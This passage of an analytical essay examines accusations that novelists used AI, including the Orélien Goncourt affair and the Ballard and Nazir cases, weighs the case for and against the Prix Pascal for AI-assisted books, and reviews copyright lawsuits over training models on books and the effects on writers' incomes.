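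Fnac appears to have let its award stand, since accounts from October and November mention the prize but not its withdrawal. The Académie Goncourt therefore considers the novel unfit even for a list of sixteen, while Fnac's 800 jurors have declared it the best of the season. The two judgments may not contradict each other, because the jurors chose the book they liked best as a text, before anyone had raised the question of AI.

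In September, Alexandre Gefen, a researcher at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, told AFP that the case was unprecedented in France but "certainly not the last". By mid-October, "Balance ton Claude" was saying it had found two more authors who had used AI to write their novels.

### Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl*

The argument had started earlier in the year in the English-speaking world. Mia Ballard, an American writer, self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2025. It attracted enough readers that Hachette took it on in Britain and then planned an American edition. Meanwhile, readers on Reddit, Goodreads and YouTube argued that the prose looked like a chatbot's.

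In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one. Ballard denied using AI herself. She said an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it, and that the affair had ruined her name.

If her account is true, a model did write the text, as the readers suspected, but someone else prompted it. They couldn't have learned this from the prose, because a model's sentences look the same whoever prompts it. Nor can the prose show who, if anyone, used a model in Orélien's case, where several people will have handled the working documents between September 2025 and March 2026. He hasn't blamed any of them, and says that there are no machine-written sentences.

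Hachette could have dropped *Shy Girl* without deciding whether Ballard's explanation was true. Publishers generally ask authors to guarantee that a manuscript is their own original work, and an author is responsible for what a hired editor adds to it. Ballard's reputation, however, depends on who used the model.

Hachette withdrew a novel over suspected AI use. Six months later Grasset, which belongs to the same group, Hachette Livre, declared absolute trust in an author facing a similar accusation. The contrast looks odd, although the facts differ and the imprints presumably make their own decisions. It suggests that in 2026 what happened to an accused author depended a good deal on which imprint handled the complaint.

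### Jamir Nazir and the Commonwealth prize

Jamir Nazir's case ended the opposite way. His story "The Serpent in the Grove" won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and the literary magazine Granta published it. Readers then attacked it as AI-generated. Dancey-Downs quotes one of the lines that confused them: "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men."

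This odd sentence could be a meaningless image produced by a model, or a writer's comic exaggeration about men who sit and stare. A reader who already suspects AI will assume the first, but there is no way to tell from the sentence alone.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated and said it was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI. It then named him the overall winner. This was brave, because the foundation could have avoided further trouble by choosing one of the other four regional winners. It would hardly have chosen Nazir, whose win was sure to raise the subject again, if it had private doubts.

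Granta decided to stop entering publishing partnerships over which it has no editorial control. It had been criticised for publishing a story that somebody else's jury had selected. The new policy lets the magazine avoid repeating this without passing judgement on Nazir. It also disadvantages writers who have done nothing wrong, since future winners of such prizes will have one fewer well-known magazine to appear in.

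### The three cases compared

| | Thélyson Orélien, *C'était ça ou mourir* | Mia Ballard, *Shy Girl* | Jamir Nazir, "The Serpent in the Grove" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who accused | "Balance ton Claude", an anonymous account in which Samuel Fitoussi later admitted a part | Readers online | Readers, after Granta published the story |
| Evidence offered | Pangram's result, with other detectors disagreeing; stylistic habits; later, AI tags in working documents and an outside analysis | The style of the prose | Odd phrasing |
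| Who decided | Académie Goncourt (25 September); Boréal (21 October) | Hachette | Commonwealth Foundation, after an investigation |
| What the author said | Used AI for research only; no sentence came from a machine | Did not use AI herself; an acquaintance who edited the book did | The foundation accepted that he had not used AI |
| What followed | Removal from the Goncourt longlist; Boréal will not reprint the novel or publish him again; the Fnac prize apparently stands | American edition cancelled, British edition discontinued | Overall winner of the prize; Granta changed its policy on partnerships |

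The accusations differed less than the order in which the institutions investigated and decided. The Commonwealth Foundation investigated before it decided. Boréal took a month and eventually examined drafts, which it had just said a publisher shouldn't have to do. The Académie Goncourt acted within a week, relying on other people's analyses. Its second list was due on 6 October, but that still left eleven days in which the jury could have asked Orélien and Grasset for the drafts.

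A jury also has fewer ways to investigate than a publisher, because it receives a finished book, has no contract with the author and cannot make anyone hand over a hard drive. It can fairly say that a place on a longlist is a favour rather than a right, so serious doubt is enough to withdraw it. This defence is weaker because the removal did more than withdraw a favour. The Academy told the country's readers that a machine had very probably written Orélien's book, and a later correction would not have restored his place in the 2026 season.

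### Race and unequal suspicion

Orélien has said from the beginning that the campaign against him was racially motivated and meant to silence him. In October he wrote that attributing his text to a machine called into question his humanity as well as his quality as a writer. Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, extends this complaint, placing the affair in a racial history in which people are too quick to suspect Black intelligence of fraud. She also blames the detection software, which she calls inquisitorial, and institutions that in her view protected their authority by shifting the problem onto one author.

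Fitoussi rejects this. He says that neither Orélien's political ideas nor the novel's subject had anything to do with the accusation, and that he wanted to defend writing at a time when he fears that reading and human creation may disappear. Atlantico's *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026) replies differently, arguing that racism should be condemned but that this shouldn't block a factual inquiry. It also raises the charge of paternalism, on the grounds that sparing a Black author the questions one would ask a white author is also unequal treatment.

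These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an accuser's motives, whether racist or well-meaning, don't determine whether Orélien or a model wrote the novel. Boréal had no apparent hostility towards him and eventually broke with him.

Motive matters much more for the choice of target. French publishers brought out 461 novels for the season, and the public heard about the detector's result for one of them. Perhaps the members of "Balance ton Claude" picked it because it was a best-seller with a place on every important list. Perhaps they tested dozens of novels and this one stood out. Or they may have found it easier to believe that a Haitian immigrant hadn't written his own successful book. They say race and politics played no part, but an outsider can't check that.

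The accusers could have made their accusation checkable by running the same detector on all sixteen books of the Goncourt longlist and publishing every score. This would have shown whether Orélien's score was exceptional and protected them from the charge of bias. If four other novels had scored as high, people could have asked why only his was in the news.

Orélien and Nazir are both presented to readers as Caribbean writers, and in both cases critics treated features of their style as signs of AI use. Orélien says the repetition and imagery people found suspicious belong to the tradition he grew up in. Two cases that the press picked for its own reasons can't establish a pattern, but it is plausible that readers in Paris or London who meet an unfamiliar way of writing may now attribute it to a chatbot.

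### The mark that stays

Dancey-Downs opposes AI-written fiction but worries about writers accused of using it. She writes that the stigma will be hard to shake off whether they used AI or not, and compares it to "a modern scarlet letter", a reference to the badge of shame in Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel.

The foundation investigated Nazir, declared itself satisfied and gave him its top prize, but anyone who looks him up will still find the accusation next to his name. Dancey-Downs reports in her article that the foundation cleared him, but she also lists him among the year's AI scandals and reprints his most mocked sentence. It's hard to see how she could have told the story without repeating the accusation, and anyone else who writes about him will have the same problem.

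Authors falsely accused of using AI have little evidence to offer. They have to show that they didn't use it during months of working alone, whereas a plagiarism charge fails if no one can find a copied source. Dated drafts, notebooks and correspondence help, but many writers don't keep them, and until recently they had no reason to. Orélien's missing manuscript history from before September 2025 looks suspicious now but would have looked ordinary in 2019.

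Accused authors also face consequences before any finding. Orélien lost his promotional tour and the book fair on the same day as the Goncourt, while Boréal was still saying that it could neither confirm nor rule out the charge. Asked for comment around that time, he said only that he wanted to look after his physical and mental health.

The accusers can answer that staying silent also does harm, because a machine-written book on the Goncourt longlist takes a place from a human novelist, who will never know. Without "Balance ton Claude", Boréal would probably not have examined its files, and Orélien might never have mentioned using AI for research. This is a good argument for publicly questioning a prize-winning book, but a weaker one for announcing under a pseudonym, based on a single program, that a man had hardly written any of his own novel.

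## The case for a prize for books written with AI

On the prize's home page, the founders of the Prix Pascal argue that authors can avoid being accused of hiding their use of AI simply by disclosing it from the start. The manifesto's five objectives are more ambitious: to push AI writing beyond what a model can already do, for the good of humanity; to get people who love literature to practise with the tools; to bring France's literary tradition together with its AI industry; to include people whom written language has kept out; and to measure every year how this kind of literature develops.

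Few writers or critics outside the organisation seem to have backed them in public. Attali lent his name to the prize, with his condition about novels. The Italian writer Massimiliano Parente called the prize good news in *La Francia inventa il premio per i romanzi scritti con l’IA* (il Giornale, 2026), although he mostly enjoyed it as an insult to other prizes. He has argued for years that Italy's Strega and Campiello go to average fiction in interchangeable prose, and he thinks a novel by an AI might be better than the usual winners.

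### Openness instead of silence

The organisers of the Prix Pascal write on its home page that AI is already present in manuscripts and bookshops, "often in silence". They give no figures, but English-language surveys suggest they are right. Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain in 2025, and about a third said they used generative AI, mostly to look things up. That year the book-promotion company BookBub surveyed more than 1,200 authors, many of them self-published. Nearly half said they used generative AI, and most of those users didn't tell their readers.

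Their silence makes sense, because authors who mention AI risk the treatment Orélien got, while those who say nothing usually face no consequences. Publishers can do little about this because everything rests on trust in the author, as RTL's headline puts it (*Tout repose sur la confiance avec l'auteur*, 2026). Even an investigation may not help much. Blick reported that Boréal looked into Orélien's novel for weeks and still admitted that it could not determine how much he had used AI. Boréal would have learned more from a truthful declaration submitted with the manuscript.

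The founders can also argue that their prize helps the Goncourt. If Claudel gets his rule excluding AI, authors who work openly with a model will need somewhere else to compete. A separate prize gives them that and leaves them less excuse for slipping their books into the Goncourt. Parente jokes along similar lines that this jury at least checks how an author wrote the book rather than how many friends he has among the jurors.

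The authors with the most to hide, however, have little reason to enter. A novelist with a publisher and a chance at the Goncourt could gain several hundred thousand sales by keeping quiet about using AI. The Prix Pascal offers an undisclosed sum and help with finding a publisher. It will therefore attract mainly people who don't mind admitting they used AI, and readers will learn nothing from their declarations about the novels on other prizes' lists.

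The openness is also limited, because the organisers promise to publish at most the winner's seed. Entrants could describe their methods in detail without the public ever seeing those descriptions.

Entrants submit their prompts, which Dancey-Downs takes as proof that a machine did the writing. She calls this a "strange reversal", but it is presumably what appeals to the organisers. The prompts prove less than she thinks, since an author may have rewritten everything the AI produced.

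Philippe Jaenada has since shown that an author can be candid about using AI without a special contest. On 6 November, three days after he won the Goncourt, he described how a phrase from ChatGPT ended up in his novel. That half-sentence was the only part of the book that came from AI, according to RTL's *Si tu veux je t'invente un cliché* (2026). The admission was easier to make because it concerned so little text and he had already won the prize. An unknown author who made the same admission in a covering letter might not have their manuscript read.

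The Prix Pascal could contribute a decent form for declaring AI use. If authors had to state in its technical file what the model did at each stage, from research to drafting chapters, publishers and other juries could copy the form. Even a jury that wanted to disallow most of the uses authors declared would find it useful.

### Credit for the conception

The organisers believe that an author who works with a model deserves credit for conceiving the book. They write in the manifesto that a machine's abilities change from year to year, but the author remains responsible for their own decisions.

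French literature has good precedents for valuing conception in this way. Auguste Maquet drafted much of *The Three Musketeers*, and Alexandre Dumas reworked the drafts and put only his own name on the cover. In 1961 Raymond Queneau published *Cent mille milliards de poèmes*, ten sonnets printed on strips so that readers can combine their lines into a hundred thousand billion different poems. Nobody could write or even read them all, and people admire the book for its idea.

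Gefen (2024) writes in *Machines à écrire* that AI makes it possible to rethink originality, what a text is and the idea of a literary work. Critics who want to do that need ambitious examples to read, and a prize might produce a few.

But neither Queneau nor Dumas stopped at the conception. Queneau also wrote all 140 lines of his sonnets, and Dumas rewrote Maquet. Leclair (2026), in *Ce qu'écrire veut dire (au temps de l'IA)*, complains that the public debate has lost sight of the literary act, which for him consists of reading and writing. He thinks AI threatens the publishing industry, which is fixated on the "story" a book has to tell, but not the need for literature. In his view, the Prix Pascal would repeat the industry's mistake by asking for a two-page pitch and calling it the seed of the work.

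Parente agrees with him on this, though he welcomes the prize. He thinks real literature comes from the choices a writer makes sentence after sentence, and from the torment of making them, and that someone who skips this to get an output and collect a prize won't produce Proust.

A book of 50,000 words has about 3,000 sentences. An author who picks the better of two drafts for each of thirty chapters makes thirty decisions about the prose, or one for every hundred sentences. If she also has the model rewrite every paragraph she finds flat, she makes many hundreds, and the organisers' claim that she directed the book becomes much more believable. So the argument from conception can hold for one entrant and fail for another, even when both have the same plot and use the same model.

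The jury can't easily tell these two entrants apart. The organisers list "choice and rejection" among the author's tasks, but an entry contains only what the author kept. To give credit for rejection, the jurors would have to see some of the discarded drafts.

The model may also have supplied the conception. Anyone can ask a chatbot for twenty unusual forms for a book about drought and pick the ninth. The author is still answerable for that choice, as the organisers say, but being answerable for an idea is different from having had it. (Whether the law would protect such a choice is a separate question.)

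Finally, the organisers want the conception to serve humanity. They point out that AI can now solve previously unsolved mathematical problems, and they ask it for a text that will advance human wisdom and self-preservation. The comparison doesn't help the jury much, because jurors can't check whether a fable about drought has made anyone wiser in the way that mathematicians can check a proof. Parente finds the requirement funny because now "not even artificial intelligence" is free to write what it likes, and he imagines the algorithm producing another consoling drama about the suburbs and climate change.

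### Writers whom written language keeps out

The manifesto also makes an argument about inclusion. Writing requires a command of written language, and people don't get an equal chance to acquire it. The organisers mention schooling, free time and the language spoken at home, as well as disorders of written language, illness and disability, none of which lessens what a person has to tell. They conclude that AI tools let such people meet the demands of literary form by conceiving the work and making choices about it.

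They cite no survey or testimony, but there is some evidence that disabled people want such tools. Elisa Shupe, a disabled veteran of the US Army, wrote a novel with ChatGPT in 2023 and defended the program as assistive technology that she needed to write. (The US Copyright Office eventually registered her selection and arrangement of the text, but not the sentences themselves.) In 2022 Google researchers gave nineteen adults with dyslexia an experimental tool, LaMPost, that used a language model to help them write emails. Its rewriting feature was popular, but the researchers concluded that the models of the time might not be accurate enough for these users. Models are much better now, so this is probably less of a problem. But writing an email is a chore, and someone who wants help with that may not want help writing a novel.

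Other disabled writers find the argument insulting. In 2024 NaNoWriMo, an American organisation that challenged people to write a 50,000-word novel every November, said that a blanket condemnation of AI had ableist and classist undertones. Writers protested loudly, and some of the angriest were disabled. They objected that the organisation was using them as an excuse and implying that they couldn't write books without a machine to do it for them, when disabled authors had been writing books since long before AI.

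The best-known French example supports them. After a stroke, the journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little except his left eyelid. He composed *Le Scaphandre et le Papillon* in his head and dictated it letter by letter, blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right one. A model that guessed the rest of each word would have spared him months of work getting his own sentences onto the page, but one that wrote the chapters from his outline would have replaced the sentences he was struggling to preserve.

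The two sides may therefore be talking about different needs. Some people know the sentences they want but have trouble typing or spelling them, so correction and dictation are enough. Others struggle to compose sentences at all, as Shupe seems to have. The second group has the stronger claim to a prize like this one, because other juries may come to tolerate a spelling tool but are unlikely to accept generated chapters.

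There is even less evidence about people with little schooling. A care worker who left school at fifteen could plausibly have a story to tell and welcome the help, but nobody seems to have asked such people whether they would want to tell it with AI.

The rules of the prize don't favour them either. Anyone who started when entries opened had 41 days to produce a book-length manuscript, and the jury also looks for a method nobody has used before, which suits people who can program. Companies may also enter, so a dyslexic beginner with a free chatbot would be competing against firms with engineers and paid access to the best models. The chatbot would help with spelling, but the beginner's lack of software skills would become a disadvantage. The organisers could fix much of this by dropping the demand for a new method, or by creating a second award without it.

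### French literature and French models

France has a great literary tradition and companies that design their own AI models, but according to the manifesto it has so far done nothing with the combination. The organisers want their contest to bring the two together. They also appeal to the "cultural exception", which France has defended in trade negotiations. This principle holds that works of art are not ordinary commodities and that the market alone shouldn't decide their fate. French policies such as fixed book prices and public arts funding follow from it, and the organisers want to extend it to works written with AI.

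The first half of this argument has some merit. Developers train most leading models largely on English text, and writers who push them hard in French could find weaknesses that a general test would miss. But of the five models the organisers name as acceptable, four are American and only Mistral is French. The first winner may well be a French book written with a Californian model, which would be fair to the entrants but would do little for French industry.

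The argument from the cultural exception is harder to make. France protects books from the market partly because a good one takes years to write and may sell only 800 copies. A model can produce pages in very little time. If books written with AI received the same public money, their authors could apply for it far more often than people who write alone, and the total funding would not grow to match. The organisers would need to explain why the slow work of conceiving a book deserves a subsidy even when writing the sentences takes almost no work. They could make that case for some books, but it isn't in the manifesto.

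The organisers' wish for more practice with AI is easier to defend. They write that people get to know these machines only by using them, and that the machines will be used for writing anyway. A novelist who has spent a month trying to get a chatbot to write a believable villain will have better-informed opinions about AI fiction than one who has only read about it, whether she ends up for or against it. She could do that without a prize, but a prize gives her a deadline, which helps.

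### What a yearly prize could measure

The organisers say nobody knows how far literature written with AI has come, because everyone argues from a few examples chosen to suit their conclusions. They have a point, since Leclair was already mocking the fuss over a prompted text that had supposedly equalled a Goncourt winner. They argue that a yearly prize with the same criteria and jurors from the same professions would yield comparable observations. After a few editions, these would provide "a measurement and not a forecast" of what the texts had become, how quickly they had changed, and how much of them came from the machine.

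As it stands, the prize would measure very little. The jurors read only books written with AI, so they can say which one is best but not whether it is better than a decent first novel by a person working alone. The prize also has only one winner a year, so five editions would give five books, each chosen by a different year's jury.

The winning novels could get better even if the models did not. Suppose the quality of the entries follows a bell curve. The best of 100 entries will then be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. If the prize became famous and drew ten times as many entries of the same average quality, its winner would be noticeably better, and the organisers might wrongly credit the models. The books would also change if the prize drew different kinds of entrants over time. The first edition may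 attract curious programmers, and the third may attract professional novelists.

The jurors may also change from year to year, and they will in any case get used to AI prose, so a trick that impresses them in 2026 may bore them in 2028. Even the conditions of entry were unsettled in the first autumn. The News International's *AI-written books can now win a literary prize* (2026), citing a report in The Guardian, gave a length of 10,000 to 50,000 words and a jury of five or six. The upper figure matches the 300,000 characters on the home page, so the organisers may simply have left out the minimum there. But a 10,000-word story and a 50,000-word book test a model very differently, and a series that mixes them would be hard to interpret.

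A better design would mix human-written manuscripts with the entries. The organisers could draw twenty entries at random from all those they receive, to show typical quality rather than the best, and add twenty unpublished manuscripts of similar length written without AI. The jurors would know that the manuscripts were mixed but not which ones were written with AI. They would mark each out of twenty and guess whether a model had helped. They would see the technical files and consider the methods only after handing in their marks.

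The organisers would need to be sure that humans wrote the human manuscripts. The safest ones predate ChatGPT and have an old email or a publisher's record to prove it. They shouldn't all be books that publishers rejected, or the AI books would win too easily. Some could come from authors who had a contract but whose publisher closed, and others from writers who never tried to publish a good book. References to current events would reveal when a book was written, so the organisers would need to leave out topical books, both human and AI.

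Ten of these manuscripts could stay secret and return to the pile each year, to correct for changes in the jury. Suppose their scores average 11 in the first year and 12 in the third, while the average for books written with AI rises from 10 to 13. The old manuscripts haven't changed, so the jurors have become a point more generous, and only two of the three points gained by the AI books reflect better writing. Jurors who had served before would have to skip the manuscripts they remembered.

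The comparison would take a manageable amount of work. Having three people read each of the forty manuscripts would mean 120 readings of three hours and twenty minutes, or 400 hours in total. Twenty paid readers could do that in twenty hours each. The result would be rough. If the manuscripts' average marks had a standard deviation of 3 points, a gap of less than about 2 points between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

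Even this design would compare books rather than ways of working, because people who choose to write with AI may be better or worse writers to begin with. To isolate the effect of using AI, someone would have to give a group of authors the same seed and choose at random who may use a model. Few people would write a whole book on those terms, so short stories are the realistic choice, and researchers have already run reader experiments with short texts.

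For the 2026 edition, the organisers could publish the number of entries, the models that entrants declared and, with the authors' permission, the technical files and opening chapters of all ten finalists. This would cost almost nothing and would let critics argue about ten books they hadn't picked themselves.

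## The case against the prize

Dancey-Downs calls the Prix Pascal a "dispiriting provocation" and doesn't think machine-made fiction should win literary prizes at all, so better judging would not win her over. Her article in Prospect makes several complaints that need different answers. She argues that prizes exist to honour and pay people for writing, that AI companies trained their models on books without asking the authors, that cheap generated books push human writers out of the market, and that a prize makes these books respectable while publishers are trying to keep them out.

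Euronews's objection to the prize's timing will no longer apply in a year without a scandal. If it is wrong to reward books written with AI, it will still be wrong then.

Neither the Société des Gens de Lettres (SGDL), which represents authors, nor the Syndicat national de l'édition (SNE), the publishers' association, seems to have issued a statement on the prize, although one would expect them to lead the opposition in France. Both are nonetheless worried about the state of their trade. The SGDL's president, Christophe Hardy, told its members in June 2026 that alarming signals of every kind were darkening their horizon, according to the SGDL's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), and both organisations are plaintiffs in a lawsuit over AI training. They may think a new contest with one winner a year is too minor to need a public response.

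### Paying people to write

A former freelance novelist argues in The Conversation that it is almost impossible to earn money from writing, and that one good reason to award prizes is to get money to "actual writers writing actual books". Even small sums help. Each year, the SGDL gives 4,000 euros, a little under three months' pay at the French minimum wage, to a promising French-language author of a first novel (SGDL, 2024). On this view, giving such money to someone who had a model draft the chapters rewards the wrong work. This objection applies especially to the Prix Pascal because companies can enter and could win.

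Organisers of established prizes are rewriting their rules to exclude AI-generated entries, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times. In 2023 the Women's Prize, a British award for fiction, began to require books "written by a single human author" (WritersServices, 2023).

Such rules can hurt the writers they are supposed to protect. According to a Euronews article on Youboox, the organisers of New Zealand's top fiction prize disqualified Stephanie Johnson's *Obligate Carnivore* and Elizabeth Smither's *Angel Train* from the 2026 awards because their publisher had put AI-generated images on the covers. A bookseller had alerted the organisers. The rule protected illustrators' craft but penalised two novelists, although apparently nobody had questioned the text of either book.

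The best reply to the objection about craft is that the Prix Pascal takes nothing from other prizes. Its founders are offering new money, in a separate competition, for books that the Women's Prize wouldn't accept. Similarly, few people think a prize for translated novels insults those who write in their own language.

Prizes also support writers less well than their defenders suggest. Overland's *And the winner isn’t* argues that they mostly go to established authors and large publishers and do little for new voices or literary innovation. By that standard, the Prix Pascal looks fairly good in principle, since it is open to unknown writers and seeks new forms. But if prizes pay human writers badly, the obvious remedy is to pay more human writers.

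New Statesman (2026) blames the juries. The magazine argued in May that the real problem with Jamir Nazir's story was that it read as if AI had generated it, not that AI had. A judge had praised the story's voice for its "restraint and quiet authority", and the magazine took this as a sign that Britain's literary establishment had forgotten what good writing is. The Commonwealth Foundation later cleared Nazir, but the criticism of juries still holds, because jurors who can't recognise bad prose will reward it whoever wrote it. This is also a concern for the Prix Pascal, whose five jurors will read only novels written with AI.

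The argument from craft is a good reason to keep AI-generated books out of the Goncourt, but not a good one for objecting to a separate prize with "IA" in its name. The objection about training data is harder to answer.

### How books get into a model

Disclosure is the Prix Pascal's main selling point, but it does nothing for authors whose books companies used to train AI without permission. Dancey-Downs makes a similar point about a charter on ethical AI use, under which agents, publishers and prize bodies were to pledge to use generative AI only in a "transparent, responsible and ethical way". The word "ethical" rings hollow, Dancey-Downs writes, when companies train their models on stolen work. The Society of Authors withdrew from the charter in October after a backlash from its members.

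To train a model on books, a developer needs them as digital files. It can license them from publishers, use books that are out of copyright, buy printed copies and scan them, or download them from pirate sites. Software then removes duplicates and page numbers and splits the text into tokens. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the software compares this prediction with what the author wrote. The software then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the author's token more likely, and repeats this process trillions of times.

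The finished model contains numbers that were adjusted slightly using all those novels. It doesn't store the novels as files, although it can sometimes reproduce passages word for word, especially ones that occurred many times in the training data. The legal disputes are mostly about the copies that companies made when they downloaded the files and fed them into the training process.

The best-known pirate collection is Books3, which holds the text of about 190,000 books. Meta used it to train the first version of its LLaMA model. Dancey-Downs cites an investigation by The Atlantic, which in 2023 published a database of the collection that let novelists search for their own books.

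### The settlement with Anthropic

Three American authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, because the company used the books to make something very different from them. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages. But he ruled that it had no right to download more than seven million pirated copies and keep them as a permanent library.

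The piracy claim was heading for trial when Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle it for at least 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars for each of roughly 480,000 works. There were far fewer works than files because many files were duplicates and the settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. The lawyers take their fees first, and authors usually have to share the rest with their publishers.

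Anthropic's settlement was for the pirated copies, though it is often described as payment for training. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have bought one second-hand copy of each book for ten dollars and scanned it. That would have cost less than five million dollars, none of it going to the authors. Most French novelists will get nothing from the settlement, since few French publishers register their books with the US Copyright Office.

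Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, disagreed with Alsup two days after Alsup's ruling. He decided a similar case in Meta's favour, but only because the authors suing Meta had brought too little evidence. He thought training on books without permission would be illegal in many cases, because the model could flood the market with competing works. Alsup had compared that worry to complaining that schools teach children to write well. American law on whether such training is legal is therefore less settled than the size of Anthropic's payment suggests.

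### French and British law

The SGDL, the SNE and the SNAC, a union of authors and composers, sued Meta in Paris in March 2025. They accuse it of using copyrighted books without permission and of "parasitism", which in French law means profiting from someone else's work and investment without paying for it.

France has no general fair use rule. Under a 2019 European directive, companies may copy texts for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owners have not opted out. How far this covers training AI models is disputed, but a company that downloads a pirate library will struggle to claim lawful access.

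The authors struggle to prove that a particular book was in the training data, because developers now say much less about their data than Meta did when it named Books3. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but not a list of titles. French senators proposed a bill in December 2025 that would make courts presume a company had used a book if the author produced evidence that made this plausible. The company would then have to prove otherwise. Scam (2026), a French society that collects royalties for authors, appealed to writers, translators, journalists, publishers and others to defend authors against AI.

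In Britain, the government proposed in December 2024 to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Authors and musicians protested, and the House of Lords repeatedly tried to force companies to disclose which works they had used. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which Parliament passed in June 2025, did not settle the matter and only required the government to report on it. In its report of March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

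The Don't Steal This Book campaign, which the Society of Authors supports, is part of this fight. The campaigners published a paperback with 88 pages of authors' names followed by 86 blank pages, which represent what will be left if the government legalises "book theft to benefit AI companies". The protest is clever, but the word "theft" covers both downloading a pirated novel and scanning a copy that the company paid for, and Alsup treated these very differently. Many authors object to both because they never gave permission.

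### What this means for the Prix Pascal

The organisers name Claude and LLaMA among the models entrants may use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars over pirated books, and France's main associations of authors and publishers are suing Meta, which makes LLaMA. The Prix Pascal manifesto raises the question of who owns works written with AI but doesn't mention the people who own the books the models learned from. This is a serious omission in a text that appeals to the principle that a work of art is no ordinary commodity.

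Entrants have a decent defence, since they didn't train the models and the companies had already copied the books before anyone wrote for the contest. A novelist who uses ChatGPT only for research benefits from the same copying, so anyone who condemns the Prix Pascal on these grounds should condemn that too, and few of its critics do. Cancelling the prize also wouldn't compensate any author whose books were copied.

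This defence is weaker for the organisers, who chose to promote the tools and could do something about the problem. A rule against models whose makers face copyright suits would exclude nearly all the good models, but the organisers could give a second award for a book written with a model trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright texts. Pleias, a company in Paris, has trained small models on open data, though they would probably write a worse novel than Claude. The organisers could also pay part of the award into a fund for authors. At the very least, they could say in the manifesto what they think of the lawsuit.

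The objection would largely disappear if developers asked authors for permission and paid them. It is therefore an objection to how companies built the current models, and someone can hold it firmly without objecting to fiction written with AI.

### Cheap books and writers' incomes

Dancey-Downs shares Chhabria's worry about a flooded market and describes Amazon as awash with generated books. Bowker, the American ISBN agency, counted 3.5 million self-published titles in 2025, up from 2.5 million the year before, according to FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing*. Traditional publishers brought out 642,000. The newsletter also cites a Stony Brook University study, which found that 20% of more than 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon were "substantially" written by AI.

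The study's 20% can't reliably be applied to Bowker's total of 3.5 million to conclude that AI now writes 700,000 books, more than all the traditional publishers bring out. The study covered novels, while Bowker's total includes cookbooks, memoirs and probably puzzle books. The total also leaves out many Kindle books, which don't need an ISBN. And the 20% depends on how well the researchers could recognise AI-generated text.

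Even if the figure of 700,000 were right and nobody had published an AI-generated book in 2024, AI would explain only 70% of the increase of one million titles. Bowker's figures show that self-publishing grew by 40% in a year, but not how much of the growth came from AI.

Title counts also don't measure sales. A generated romance that nobody buys takes no readers from a human novelist, though it may make her book harder to find. The damage is easier to see where authors share a fixed sum. Amazon pays authors in its Kindle Unlimited subscription service from a monthly pool, according to how many pages customers read. If generated books accounted for 5% of those pages, human authors would share the remaining 95% of the pool.

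Generated texts can also use up editors' time, even when they are bad, because somebody has to open them. Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, closed to submissions in February 2023 after it received about 500 machine-written stories in less than three weeks, alongside about 700 genuine ones.

In Britain, the median income of authors who spend at least half their working time on writing fell from £12,330 in 2006 to £7,000 in 2022, according to surveys for the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society. The drop is considerably bigger after adjusting for inflation. ChatGPT can't have caused this drop, because it came out at the end of November 2022.

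The evidence for more recent years is mainly authors' own impressions. In Collett's 2025 survey of British novelists, 39% said that generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to do so in future. They may well be right, particularly those who also translate or write advertising copy. But a novelist whose royalties shrink can't easily tell whether she lost readers to AI-generated books, other human authors or television.

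French writers also have problems unrelated to AI. The government's 2026 budget bill proposed to cut state funding for books by 25% and funding for the Centre national du livre, which gives grants to authors, by 15%, according to SAIF's *Lettre ouverte à monsieur le Président de la République*. Hardy complained in 2024 that authors earn nothing when readers buy their books second-hand. For a typical literary novelist in France, these problems may still matter more than AI-generated novels, though that could change quickly.

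The Prix Pascal would add very little to what self-publishers already produce. If it drew 1,000 entries and every author then put the book on Amazon, those books would amount to less than 0.03% of the titles Bowker counted.

The questions and answers on the Prix Pascal home page give opponents a better argument. The organisers accept books already on sale through Amazon's self-publishing service, because they count a book as "unpublished" if no traditional publisher has brought it out. They also say they particularly encourage non-fiction, such as essays and memoirs, although the founders had asked for fiction when they announced the prize. Someone who generates fifty self-help books a year could therefore enter the best of them, as long as it was long enough. The jury would probably reject it, but allowing such entries is an odd choice when critics already associate AI books with the worst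 titles on Amazon. The organisers could prevent this by requiring a manuscript that has never been sold.

### Making AI fiction respectable

In its summary of the article, Prospect accuses the prize of sending "exactly the wrong message" while publishers are cutting ties with authors accused of using AI. Publishers are less united than this implies. On the day the article appeared, Jonniaux (2026) reported in *Robert Laffont va publier un premier roman écrit à l'IA* that Laffont, a major Paris publisher, would publish a novel that had started as a machine-generated first draft. Laffont announced this only about two weeks after the Prix Pascal opened, so it probably made the decision without encouragement from the prize.

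Publishers' contracts don't clearly separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of AI either. FutureParty reports that they require originality largely for copyright reasons. A generated novel can be original in the sense that nobody has published its sentences before. Two publishers told The New York Times anonymously that they had come across authors quietly using AI, and they seem to mind most that they found out afterwards.

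Dancey-Downs writes of the "immediate deceit" of passing off machine writing as human. The Prix Pascal's disclosure rule addresses this well, because nobody can commit that deceit by entering the contest.

The answer covers the jury and the winner's readers, but not necessarily anyone who reads the losing entries. An author who comes eleventh can put the book on Amazon the next day without mentioning that it was written with AI. Amazon requires self-publishers to tell the company about AI-generated text, but it doesn't tell customers. The organisers could, at no expense, ask entrants to promise that any later edition will carry the same declaration they gave the jury, although they would have trouble enforcing this.

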